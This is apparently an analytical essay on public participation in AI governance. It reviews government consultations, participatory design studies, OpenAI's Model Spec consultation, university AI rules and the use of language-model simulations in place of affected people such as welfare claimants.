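| Open for comment | February to March 2024, five weeks | January to February 2024, nine days | June to August 2023, nine weeks |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published |
| Government's next document | Report in July 2024 | Final roadmap after six days | Interim response after five months |

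Few people took part. Even Australia received only about one submission per 50,000 residents. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. It publicised them mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and an official notice. Colombia's science ministry used its website and social media but did not attach the draft roadmap, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

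Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall and eleven round tables with 549 attendances in all. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that interest may also have been higher because the royal commission on the Robodebt scheme reported during the consultation.

The three governments also replied differently. Six days before the comment period closed, the NTIA's head said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's final report did not show how the comments had shaped it. The report advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being. Anonymous commenters had argued strongly for open models, but this does not show that they changed the agency's mind.

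Colombia's ministry said that citizens' views had improved its roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and highlighted no changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details, the ministry said that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. A marked-up copy of the draft would have shown whether the team had incorporated those comments.

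Australia's interim response addressed points from particular submissions, including those by the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. The government also set up a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards, in response to submissions that urged specialised oversight.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy because of the comments. This is a little harsh on Australia, since its expert group is a recorded effect of public input. But the group operated only until September 2024, and creating it did not in itself change or stop any AI system. The study relies mostly on what governments published, so it detects replies to comments better than it detects their influence on policy. For example, a Colombian official could have rewritten a paragraph after reading a comment without telling anyone.

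### Participatory projects up to 2023

Public comments usually concern policy, several steps away from any particular system. People who help design a system might have more effect on it. Delgado and colleagues tested this in a 2023 review of 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI.

| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people shape the user interface | 80 |
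| Met the same people more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let people influence the model, such as the data it considers or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let people rule out AI | 0 |

In a typical project, a claimant could influence how a fraud score appeared on screen, but not what counted as a high score or whether the agency used fraud scores at all.

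The zero in the last row shows that refusal was not an option in published AI projects, but it cannot show how often people prevented a project from starting. Delgado and colleagues looked for papers that described the design of an AI system. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI at the start, the team would probably not have written such a paper.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who wrote these papers. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, money or permission. Managers and funders had often already decided to use AI, which left only the details to discuss. One researcher admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was still better than nothing. Another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change their plans because of what participants wanted.

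### Attitudes inside AI companies in 2022

That researcher's doubts fit the results of a study from the same period. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees supported public participation. Some regarded it as an obligation, and others thought it would help the company make a product that more people wanted.

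They gave several reasons why it rarely happened:

- It cost a lot, and its benefits were hard to measure.
- No particular team was responsible for it, and companies did not reward staff who took it on.
- Staff worried about exploiting participants from marginalised groups.
- Companies saw little advantage in publishing what they had learned, and some of it might be commercially valuable.
- People found it hard to discuss a general-purpose model without a specific use in mind.

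Groves and colleagues found that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs they studied. When companies consulted outsiders, they mostly asked subject experts to comment on a product's design or usability. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and said that years of bad headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue".

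Twelve interviews cannot show how common any of this was. But the researchers mainly approached people with a known interest in the subject, and even they could describe few examples from their own companies, so participation was probably rarer among their colleagues.

Interviewees generally wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation, although one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two mentioned patient involvement in American medical device regulation as a possible model. A legal duty would help with the incentive problem, because managers could no longer treat participation as an optional expense.

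### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI has since published far more about its use of public input than these interviews would suggest. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, affects hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes to it.

A larger exercise followed, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes:

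1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.
2. Each person saw between five and 20 requests to a chatbot for which the best answer was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI looked for patterns where people and the AI model disagreed, and turned them into proposed changes. Researchers wrote some of the proposals and an automated system wrote others.
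5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided what to do with them.

People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. This figure does not measure influence, since people can agree with a rule they had no part in writing. It may also be somewhat higher than people's agreement with the Spec itself, because OpenAI had earlier trained the model on human preference data.

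OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, reports three of the outcomes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports the change on political content.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
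| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI adopted other changes too, so these three cases cannot show how often it accepted proposals. They do suggest that it was more open to proposals that fit its existing rules or plans than to ones that would change its principles. The proposal it adopted only clarified an existing permission, and it had already intended to allow erotica for adults at some point. It rejected the proposal on tailored political content, which would have changed a principle.

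OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting what most participants wanted. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who sees a single persuasive message has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. Because an organiser can be right to reject a popular proposal, the number of proposals it adopts is a poor measure of whether it listened, unless it also publishes its reasons for rejecting the others.

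The design had other weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. The company chose the requests, and it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also expects to adopt fewer public proposals for the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users and app developers cannot override. So the public has the most influence on settings that a user could change anyway.

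### From a changed rule to a changed model

A new sentence in the Model Spec does not change a model until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour the company hopes to reach within three months, and that its current models do not yet follow all of it. Staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one input, alongside problems found in testing, changes in safety policy and new products.

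With this explanation, OpenAI released tests that measure how well its models follow the Spec. An outsider could use similar tests to trace one public proposal through to a model's behavior. They would run the same political requests on a model from before the change and on one trained afterwards, then compare the answers. Any difference could have other causes, because OpenAI changes many things between models.

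The company also reused the participants' comments. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers, some written by participants and others supplied for them to rate. One was that an answer to a question about universal basic income should cite real trials. The researchers also made a shorter list with at most four compatible criteria per request, but they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

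They then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people want, but they predict an individual's choice only modestly better than chance. Other developers can use the criteria to check their own models, but they are not required to.

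### Students and university AI rules

A university is much smaller than OpenAI, and students can meet the people who write its rules. Six universities tried public input at this scale in the AI Aware Universities project. The American University in Bulgaria (AUBG) led the project, with Bard College Berlin, Central European University, the Bratislava school BISLA, European Humanities University and LCC International University. According to AUBG, the project first received $15,000 and then won additional funding. The project was part of a programme led by People Powered, which promotes participatory democracy.

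The subtitle of People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (September 2026) describes the students as "in charge", but their formal role seems to have been more modest. According to BISLA's *AI Aware Universities*, the plan was for four student workshops to produce recommendations for university policies, with faculty and staff included in the discussions.

AUBG had scheduled the work for April 2024 to April 2025, before the write-up. In May 2025 the organisers gave a talk about it to a network of international universities. *Deliberating AI*, AMICAL's summary of the talk, mentions difficulties with "institutional power dynamics" and conflicting interests, but reports that the workshops led to policy discussions and agreements. Such an agreement would be good evidence of influence if it specified the rule that a university had changed and the workshop where participants had asked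 for the change.

The University of Turku in Finland recorded its students' requests before revising its AI guidelines, so anyone can compare the next version with those requests. In April 2026, 470 students from all its faculties discussed the use of AI in their studies and produced 258 recommendations. University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the discussions reduced these to six main messages, including requests for clear guidelines and for training. The researchers presented the results to the university's management on 27 May.

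However, a request for "clear guidelines" is easy to grant, because the university could satisfy it by publishing either a clear ban or a clear permission. The more specific recommendations among the 258 would be a better test of whether public input changes what is built and deployed.

### Final decisions, timing and replies

The organiser kept the final decision in all of these cases. The cases differed in when the organiser asked for public input and what it told participants afterwards.

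| Case | Who decided | When it asked people | What it told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NTIA | Before it wrote its report | That it had listened |
| Colombia | Science ministry | After it wrote a draft | That comments had improved the roadmap |
| Australia | Government | After a discussion paper, before new rules | How it would act on some of the submissions |
| OpenAI | Company staff | When the Model Spec was already in use | Which proposals it adopted, deferred or rejected |
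| Six universities | Apparently the universities | While they developed their policies | Organisers reported discussions and agreements |
| Turku | University management | Before it updated its guidelines | That the guidelines would take account of students' views |

When people are consulted affects how much they can change. Global Student Forum, an international student body, argues that students do not participate meaningfully if they are shown a finished policy and asked for comments shortly before it is adopted. It wants students to help identify the problems and assess proposed technologies from the start. By that standard, the nine-day comment period on a Colombian draft came far too late and was far too short.

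But asking the public early makes its influence harder to document, because there is no earlier draft to compare with the final version. An organiser could solve this by publishing a short note of its initial plans before the first meeting. For example, a hospital considering an AI scribe could list on one page its preferred supplier, the clinics that would use the scribe and how long it intended to keep recordings.

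No participant was known to have an enforceable right to a reply. American agencies must answer significant objections when they make binding rules, but the NTIA was only collecting views for a report. Australia and OpenAI gave the most informative replies, but they did so voluntarily and could give less informative ones next time.

To improve consultations, Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments explain AI in plain language, advertise their consultations through people the public trusts, hold regular online town halls, and make sure that people without reliable internet access can take part. They also recommend that governments try new methods such as public challenges, keep a permanent portal with a named contact, and show how they responded to public input.

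Most of these measures would bring in more comments from a wider range of people, but only the last directly affects whether comments make a difference. An organiser that ignored 326 comments could also ignore 30,000, which would disappoint more people. Governments should therefore commit to a form of reply before they pay for more publicity. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a consultation, so many may see little reason to respond until they see other people's comments adopted.

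A useful reply would list each main request, the decision, the reason and the date by which any change takes effect. This need not take much staff time. Spending half an hour on each of the 258 recommendations would take Turku's management 129 hours. It could save time by grouping similar recommendations, answering each group once, and letting students point out any that were in the wrong group.

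### The lack of comparison groups

Even a detailed reply cannot prove what an organiser would have done without public input. Almost none of these exercises had a comparison group of similar organisations or decisions without it. Organisers who invite comments may be the ones most willing to change, and other events can lead them to make the same changes. Australia's government, for example, might have set up an expert group after the Robodebt scandal even if nobody had written to it.

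Some experiments make comparisons, but they answer narrower questions. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI showed how the public's principles affected a model, but not whether Anthropic would adopt them for its products. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to study how differences between groups of raters affect a model. Aaronson and Moreno describe a study in which people tried both an ordinary chat room and a system that used AI to connect their discussions. More than 80% felt "more heard" with the AI system. This is not evidence of influence, because people can feel heard by an organisation that then does what it had already planned.

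Hospitals could provide a better test, because many of them make similar decisions. Suppose 40 hospital trusts plan to buy an AI scribe. Each writes down its intended terms, and a lottery then selects 20 trusts to hold a patient panel before signing. If 12 of those 20 keep the scribe out of mental health clinics, compared with five of the others, the panels probably caused some of the difference, though with so few trusts, chance could still explain part of it.

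The trusts would also share suppliers. If one supplier responded to the panels by adding a switch that turned the scribe off in sensitive appointments, every customer would get it, including trusts without a panel. The comparison would then understate the panels' influence. Researchers would have to track changes to the products as well as the trusts' contracts.

This method does not work for a single foundation model, because the developer makes only one decision about releasing it. Instead, the developer could give an outside assessor a sealed copy of its plans before reading the public's comments. The assessor would publish those plans when the developer announced its decision. A developer could still cheat by submitting an unpopular plan it never meant to carry out and then dropping it when the public objected, so the assessor would also need access to the developer's internal records.

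## Who speaks for the people affected?

An organiser who replies carefully to every request may still have consulted the wrong people. Suppose a city's welfare office wants software that scores benefit claims for fraud. It could consult a representative panel of the whole city, since every resident pays for the benefits and might need them one day. The panel would show what residents in general would accept. Or the office could consult claimants, who know what happens when a payment stops and have the strongest reason to look for faults, because they may lose their income if the software makes a mistake.

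### A random panel and a small group

Suppose the software affects 2% of residents and a lottery fills 40 seats. The panel will contain 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 claimants on average. Each seat has a 98% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the panel contains no claimant at all is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

Another 36% of such panels would contain exactly one claimant, who would have to speak for all other claimants. The city would need 149 seats for a 95% chance of including at least one claimant.

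Reserving ten of the 40 seats for claimants solves this problem. Ten people can compare experiences and disagree with one another, which a single claimant cannot do. Ten is still too few to be a representative sample of claimants. If one claimant in ten is deaf, for example, the chance that none of the ten is deaf is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Reserving seats also makes representation unequal. In a city of 100,000 people, 2,000 of them claimants, ten seats would go to claimants and 30 to other residents. A claimant's chance of selection would be 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 3,300 for anyone else. Claimants would also hold a quarter of the votes while making up 2% of the city.

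Pollsters correct for overrepresentation by weighting. They would count each claimant's answer as 0.08 of a person and everyone else's as about 1.31, which brings claimants back to 2% of the result. This works for survey answers, but people in a discussion can't weight each other's arguments that way. If the city weighted the final vote, it would take back most of the power that the reserved seats had given claimants. It could instead publish two counts, one for claimants and one for the other members, and ask the council to give reasons if it overrides the claimants.

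Which panel is better depends on the question. All residents have a similar right to decide how much the city spends on detecting fraud. Claimants are better placed to judge whether a warning letter makes sense and leaves enough time to reply. The hardest question is how many innocent people the office may investigate for each fraud it catches, because taxpayers pay for the fraud it misses, while claimants are harmed when it investigates them by mistake.

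### How AI projects find participants

Most AI projects choose participants much less systematically. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI, and interviewed five researchers with experience of recruiting them. According to an appendix to the paper, people who would use the system took part in 24 projects and people who created its data in 23, but people the system would help make decisions about took part in only 14. In the welfare office, that would mean asking caseworkers more often than claimants.

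Of the 37 projects, 22 recruited people through organisations such as charities and universities, 17 through advertisements, websites and other media, ten through personal networks and six at events. Many projects combined several methods. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did in five. Twenty projects did not fully document how they had found people, so others cannot easily check whom they missed.

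The five interviewees described several obstacles:

- Funders paid for community projects less readily than for defence work, and offered little for maintaining a system afterwards.
- Ethics approval and other logistics could have added years to a project, so one team left out a group it had wanted to include.
- Some communities distrusted researchers because of what their university had done in the past.
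- Technical researchers often had no training in approaching community members.
- Cold calls frequently failed. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration.

All five therefore relied heavily on people they already knew. One warned that if you stay "too close to home", you keep talking to people with the same interests.

*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports similar findings from interviews with 18 people who bring participants into machine learning projects. They too relied on earlier relationships and found it harder to involve people affected by a system than to involve its users. Both sets of interviews covered people already committed to participation, so less committed teams probably reach even fewer of those affected. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which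 70% of practitioners admitted that their samples were not inclusive. Sharvari Bondre, writing for a Munich institute on AI ethics, says that educated people who are comfortable with technology usually dominate because they are easiest to reach.

A welfare office has an advantage over most of these projects because it has a list of claimants. It could hold the lottery among them, combining random selection with direct experience. The list should include people whose benefits the office recently stopped, since they may know most about its mistakes. An independent organiser should send the invitations and keep the replies confidential, or claimants may worry that criticism will affect their payments. This method works less well for an AI scribe, because a hospital has no list of the relatives patients mention.

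### Payment and repeated requests

Participation takes time that organisers often do not pay for. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees insisted that a project should pay both participants and the staff and organisation that coordinate them. Rates vary a lot. Kim and colleagues gave each researcher a $50 gift card for an hour's interview, four times what members of the Snohomish assembly received per hour. A payment can also reduce claimants' benefits if the welfare office counts it as income. The city should settle that before it invites anyone.

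Money does not give people more time to participate, and reserving seats for small groups makes their shortage of time worse. Suppose the city convenes 50 panels a year, each with ten seats for claimants and 30 for other residents.

| | Seats per year | People | Average time between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 500 | 2,000 | 4 years |
| Other residents | 1,500 | 98,000 | 65 years |

Serving once every four years may be tolerable, but if only 100 claimants are willing and well enough to take part, each would have to serve five times a year. Participation fatigue therefore falls mainly on the people oversampling is meant to help, and it gets worse as the number of systems grows.

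The city could reduce the burden by asking about several similar systems at once and publishing what claimants said, so the next department does not repeat the questions. It could also pay a standing group for fixed terms, although members who serve too long may come to think like the officials they meet. People are more willing to give their time if it leads to results, but three of the five researchers told Kim and colleagues that nonprofits had stopped using the software their projects had built.

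### Organisations and professionals as stand-ins

Delgado and colleagues found that when time or money ran out, project organisers used both human and algorithmic stand-ins to speak for the people affected.

Advocacy groups are often the best of these. A claimants' union has seen hundreds of cases, has the resources to learn how fraud scores work, and can keep up the pressure after a meeting ends. But groups that speak about the same people can want different things. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, note that carers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma. An organiser can check a group's claim to speak for others by asking how many affected people belong to it and whether they can replace its leaders. A group run by its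 members passes that test more easily than a charity run on their behalf.

Professionals who work with affected people are easier to find and may see patterns that no single client can. Bondre describes a Danish project in which data scientists set out to build software to profile unemployed people. Caseworkers told them that the real problem was contradictions in how the job centres worked. But caseworkers have their own stake in the result, and their interests can differ from their clients'. Software that saves a caseworker an hour may cost a claimant a month's rent, so professionals are less reliable on what clients would accept than on how an office works.

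### Simulated participants

Language models are the cheapest stand-ins for the people affected. In "silicon sampling", a researcher gives a model the profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old disabled woman on a low income, and asks it to answer a survey as that person would. The researcher repeats this with many profiles to simulate a population, then compares the answers with those of real people.

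Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). In a later version of the study, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to other questions, mostly about social attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched |
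|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic profile | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model a person's demographic profile was barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The simulation was much better when the model had a long account from the person it was imitating, but getting that account required a two-hour interview with them.

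Individual errors would matter less if they cancelled out within each group. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 164 combinations of model, question and method, using answers from five countries. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for matching groups' answers, but only 0.06 for reproducing which groups resemble or differ from one another. The models had mostly learned what people in general think, since in 157 of the 164 combinations, giving every group the same average answers was at least as accurate.

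Simulated answers can exaggerate differences between groups or erase them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence real Americans had in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. In the tests by *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing all of a person's demographic details changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. The two results come from different models and prompts. A welfare office cannot apply a standard correction because it would not know in advance which error its model makes.

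Simulations are often least accurate for minorities. Racial identity was the weakest attribute in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. *SimBench* (2025) tested models on questions chosen because groups disagreed about them, and reports that scores fell by 9.91 points when models simulated groups defined by religious practice, compared with 1.24 points for gender. In *SocioBench* (2025), models matched individuals' answers only 30–40% of the time overall, and did worse for Africans than for Europeans and North Americans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research from Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

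Wang and colleagues suggest that much of what a model learns about a minority may come from outsiders, because text on the internet rarely identifies its author's background. They compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023. When the models posed as non-binary or visually impaired people, their answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of that group than to what its members wrote. For example, when asked about immigration, a model posing as a visually impaired person began by apologising for being unable to "visually observe" the border.

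Simulated samples can also leave out unusual people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions were closest to each real person's. They then divided the distance for the people with the poorest matches by the same distance within the real sample. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher ratios mean worse coverage. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one American survey. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the real totals scored 1.16, although the models did not have those totals. More capable models and longer prompts sometimes did better than the crude method, but none matched a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between answers. This matters for approval because software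 often fails people in unusual circumstances, such as a claimant with two part-time jobs and a fluctuating illness.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result, though Imam's company sells simulations. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted whether a European group would be above or below its country's average about 79–83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A simple statistical model scored 77%. The models started from the real national results, so somebody still had to survey the public first.

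### Early warning and the power to refuse

The best reason to use simulations is that they are quick and cheap. Imam's own model, which is about as accurate as Claude on familiar surveys, needs roughly 0.3 seconds on a laptop to predict one group's answers to one question. The welfare office could show simulated claimants a draft letter and find a confusing sentence the same afternoon. Real claimants could then use their limited time on harder questions. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a simulated crowd that reveals weak points in an evacuation plan before anyone is in danger. Wang and colleagues accept that simulations may sometimes supplement real participants, for instance in a pilot study or where the material would distress people.

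A simulation does not have to be very accurate for this purpose, because a false alarm wastes only an hour of someone's time. But the office learns little when the simulation raises no alarm, because the problems a model misses may be those of the people it simulates worst. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) likewise recommends using simulations to refine a study and spot risks, and advises against replacing people with them. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) applies a similar limit to a design tool about cognitive diversity. Its language model sets out assumptions that designers can inspect and edit, and does not speak as a neurodivergent person.

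The main objection is that predicting people's answer does not replace asking them, however good the model. A bank may be nearly certain that a customer would accept a loan, but it still needs her signature. Similarly, *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls this "technocratic ventriloquism". Simulated claimants have not agreed to speak for anyone. They cannot go to a newspaper, sue the city or walk out of the meeting, and an official who dislikes their answer can change the prompt and ask again.

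This objection is weaker when simulations replace a poor consultation, because someone who fills in a survey cannot refuse the system either. But a real respondent can write in the margin that the office asked the wrong question, tell other claimants about the plan, and complain later that the office ignored her.

Accuracy also creates a risk, because an office that could predict claimants' reactions could look for the benefit cuts they were least likely to resist. Luo and colleagues warn that a government could use a simulation of immigrants to improve services or to make deportations more effective. They would require that the people concerned help choose the scenarios, check the model against their own experience, and have a formal opportunity to contest the results. They also want independent validation and a record of who made each decision. These conditions are sensible for a simulation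 that influences policy, although meeting them would take up much of the time the simulation was supposed to save, and they would be excessive for checking the wording of a letter.

### How the four views answer the question

Each of the four views on approval gives claimants different spokespeople, and each is likely to miss different people.

| View | Who speaks for claimants | Who may go unheard |
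|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Elected legislators and the experts whom their agencies appoint | Claimants with problems that nobody thought to measure |
| Decision by affected communities | Organisations that claimants form or choose | Claimants who belong to no organisation |
| Mini-publics | Residents chosen by lot, perhaps with reserved seats | Groups too small to have a quota |
| Approval by default | Anyone with standing who objects | People who do not know about the software or cannot complain |

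Part of this dispute is about fairness. If 2% of residents bear nearly all the risk, evidence cannot settle whether they should have 2% of the votes, a quarter of them or a veto. But supporters of each view also claim that the spokespeople they favor know what the affected people need, and researchers could test that.

Suppose 20 welfare offices plan to buy similar fraud software. Each gives the same information to a random panel, a panel with reserved seats, a claimants' organisation, a group of caseworkers and a set of simulated claimants. Every group lists the faults it expects and the changes it wants. Researchers then show the lists to a new random sample of claimants, without saying who wrote them, and ask which comes closest to their own concerns. If claimants regularly preferred the caseworkers' list to the claimants' organisation's, the organisation would have a weaker case for speaking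 for claimants.

A year later, an auditor compares the lists with the faults that occurred. The auditor has to examine a random sample of decisions as well as appeals, because many people never appeal. By then, offices will have fixed some of the faults that the groups predicted, so the auditor should also run the original software on old claims to see which warnings were right. The simulated claimants' list needs a date and a seal so that nobody can improve it afterwards. Imam has done something similar for a planned metro closure, recording a digital fingerprint of the predictions so that others can score them once passengers have had to change their journeys.
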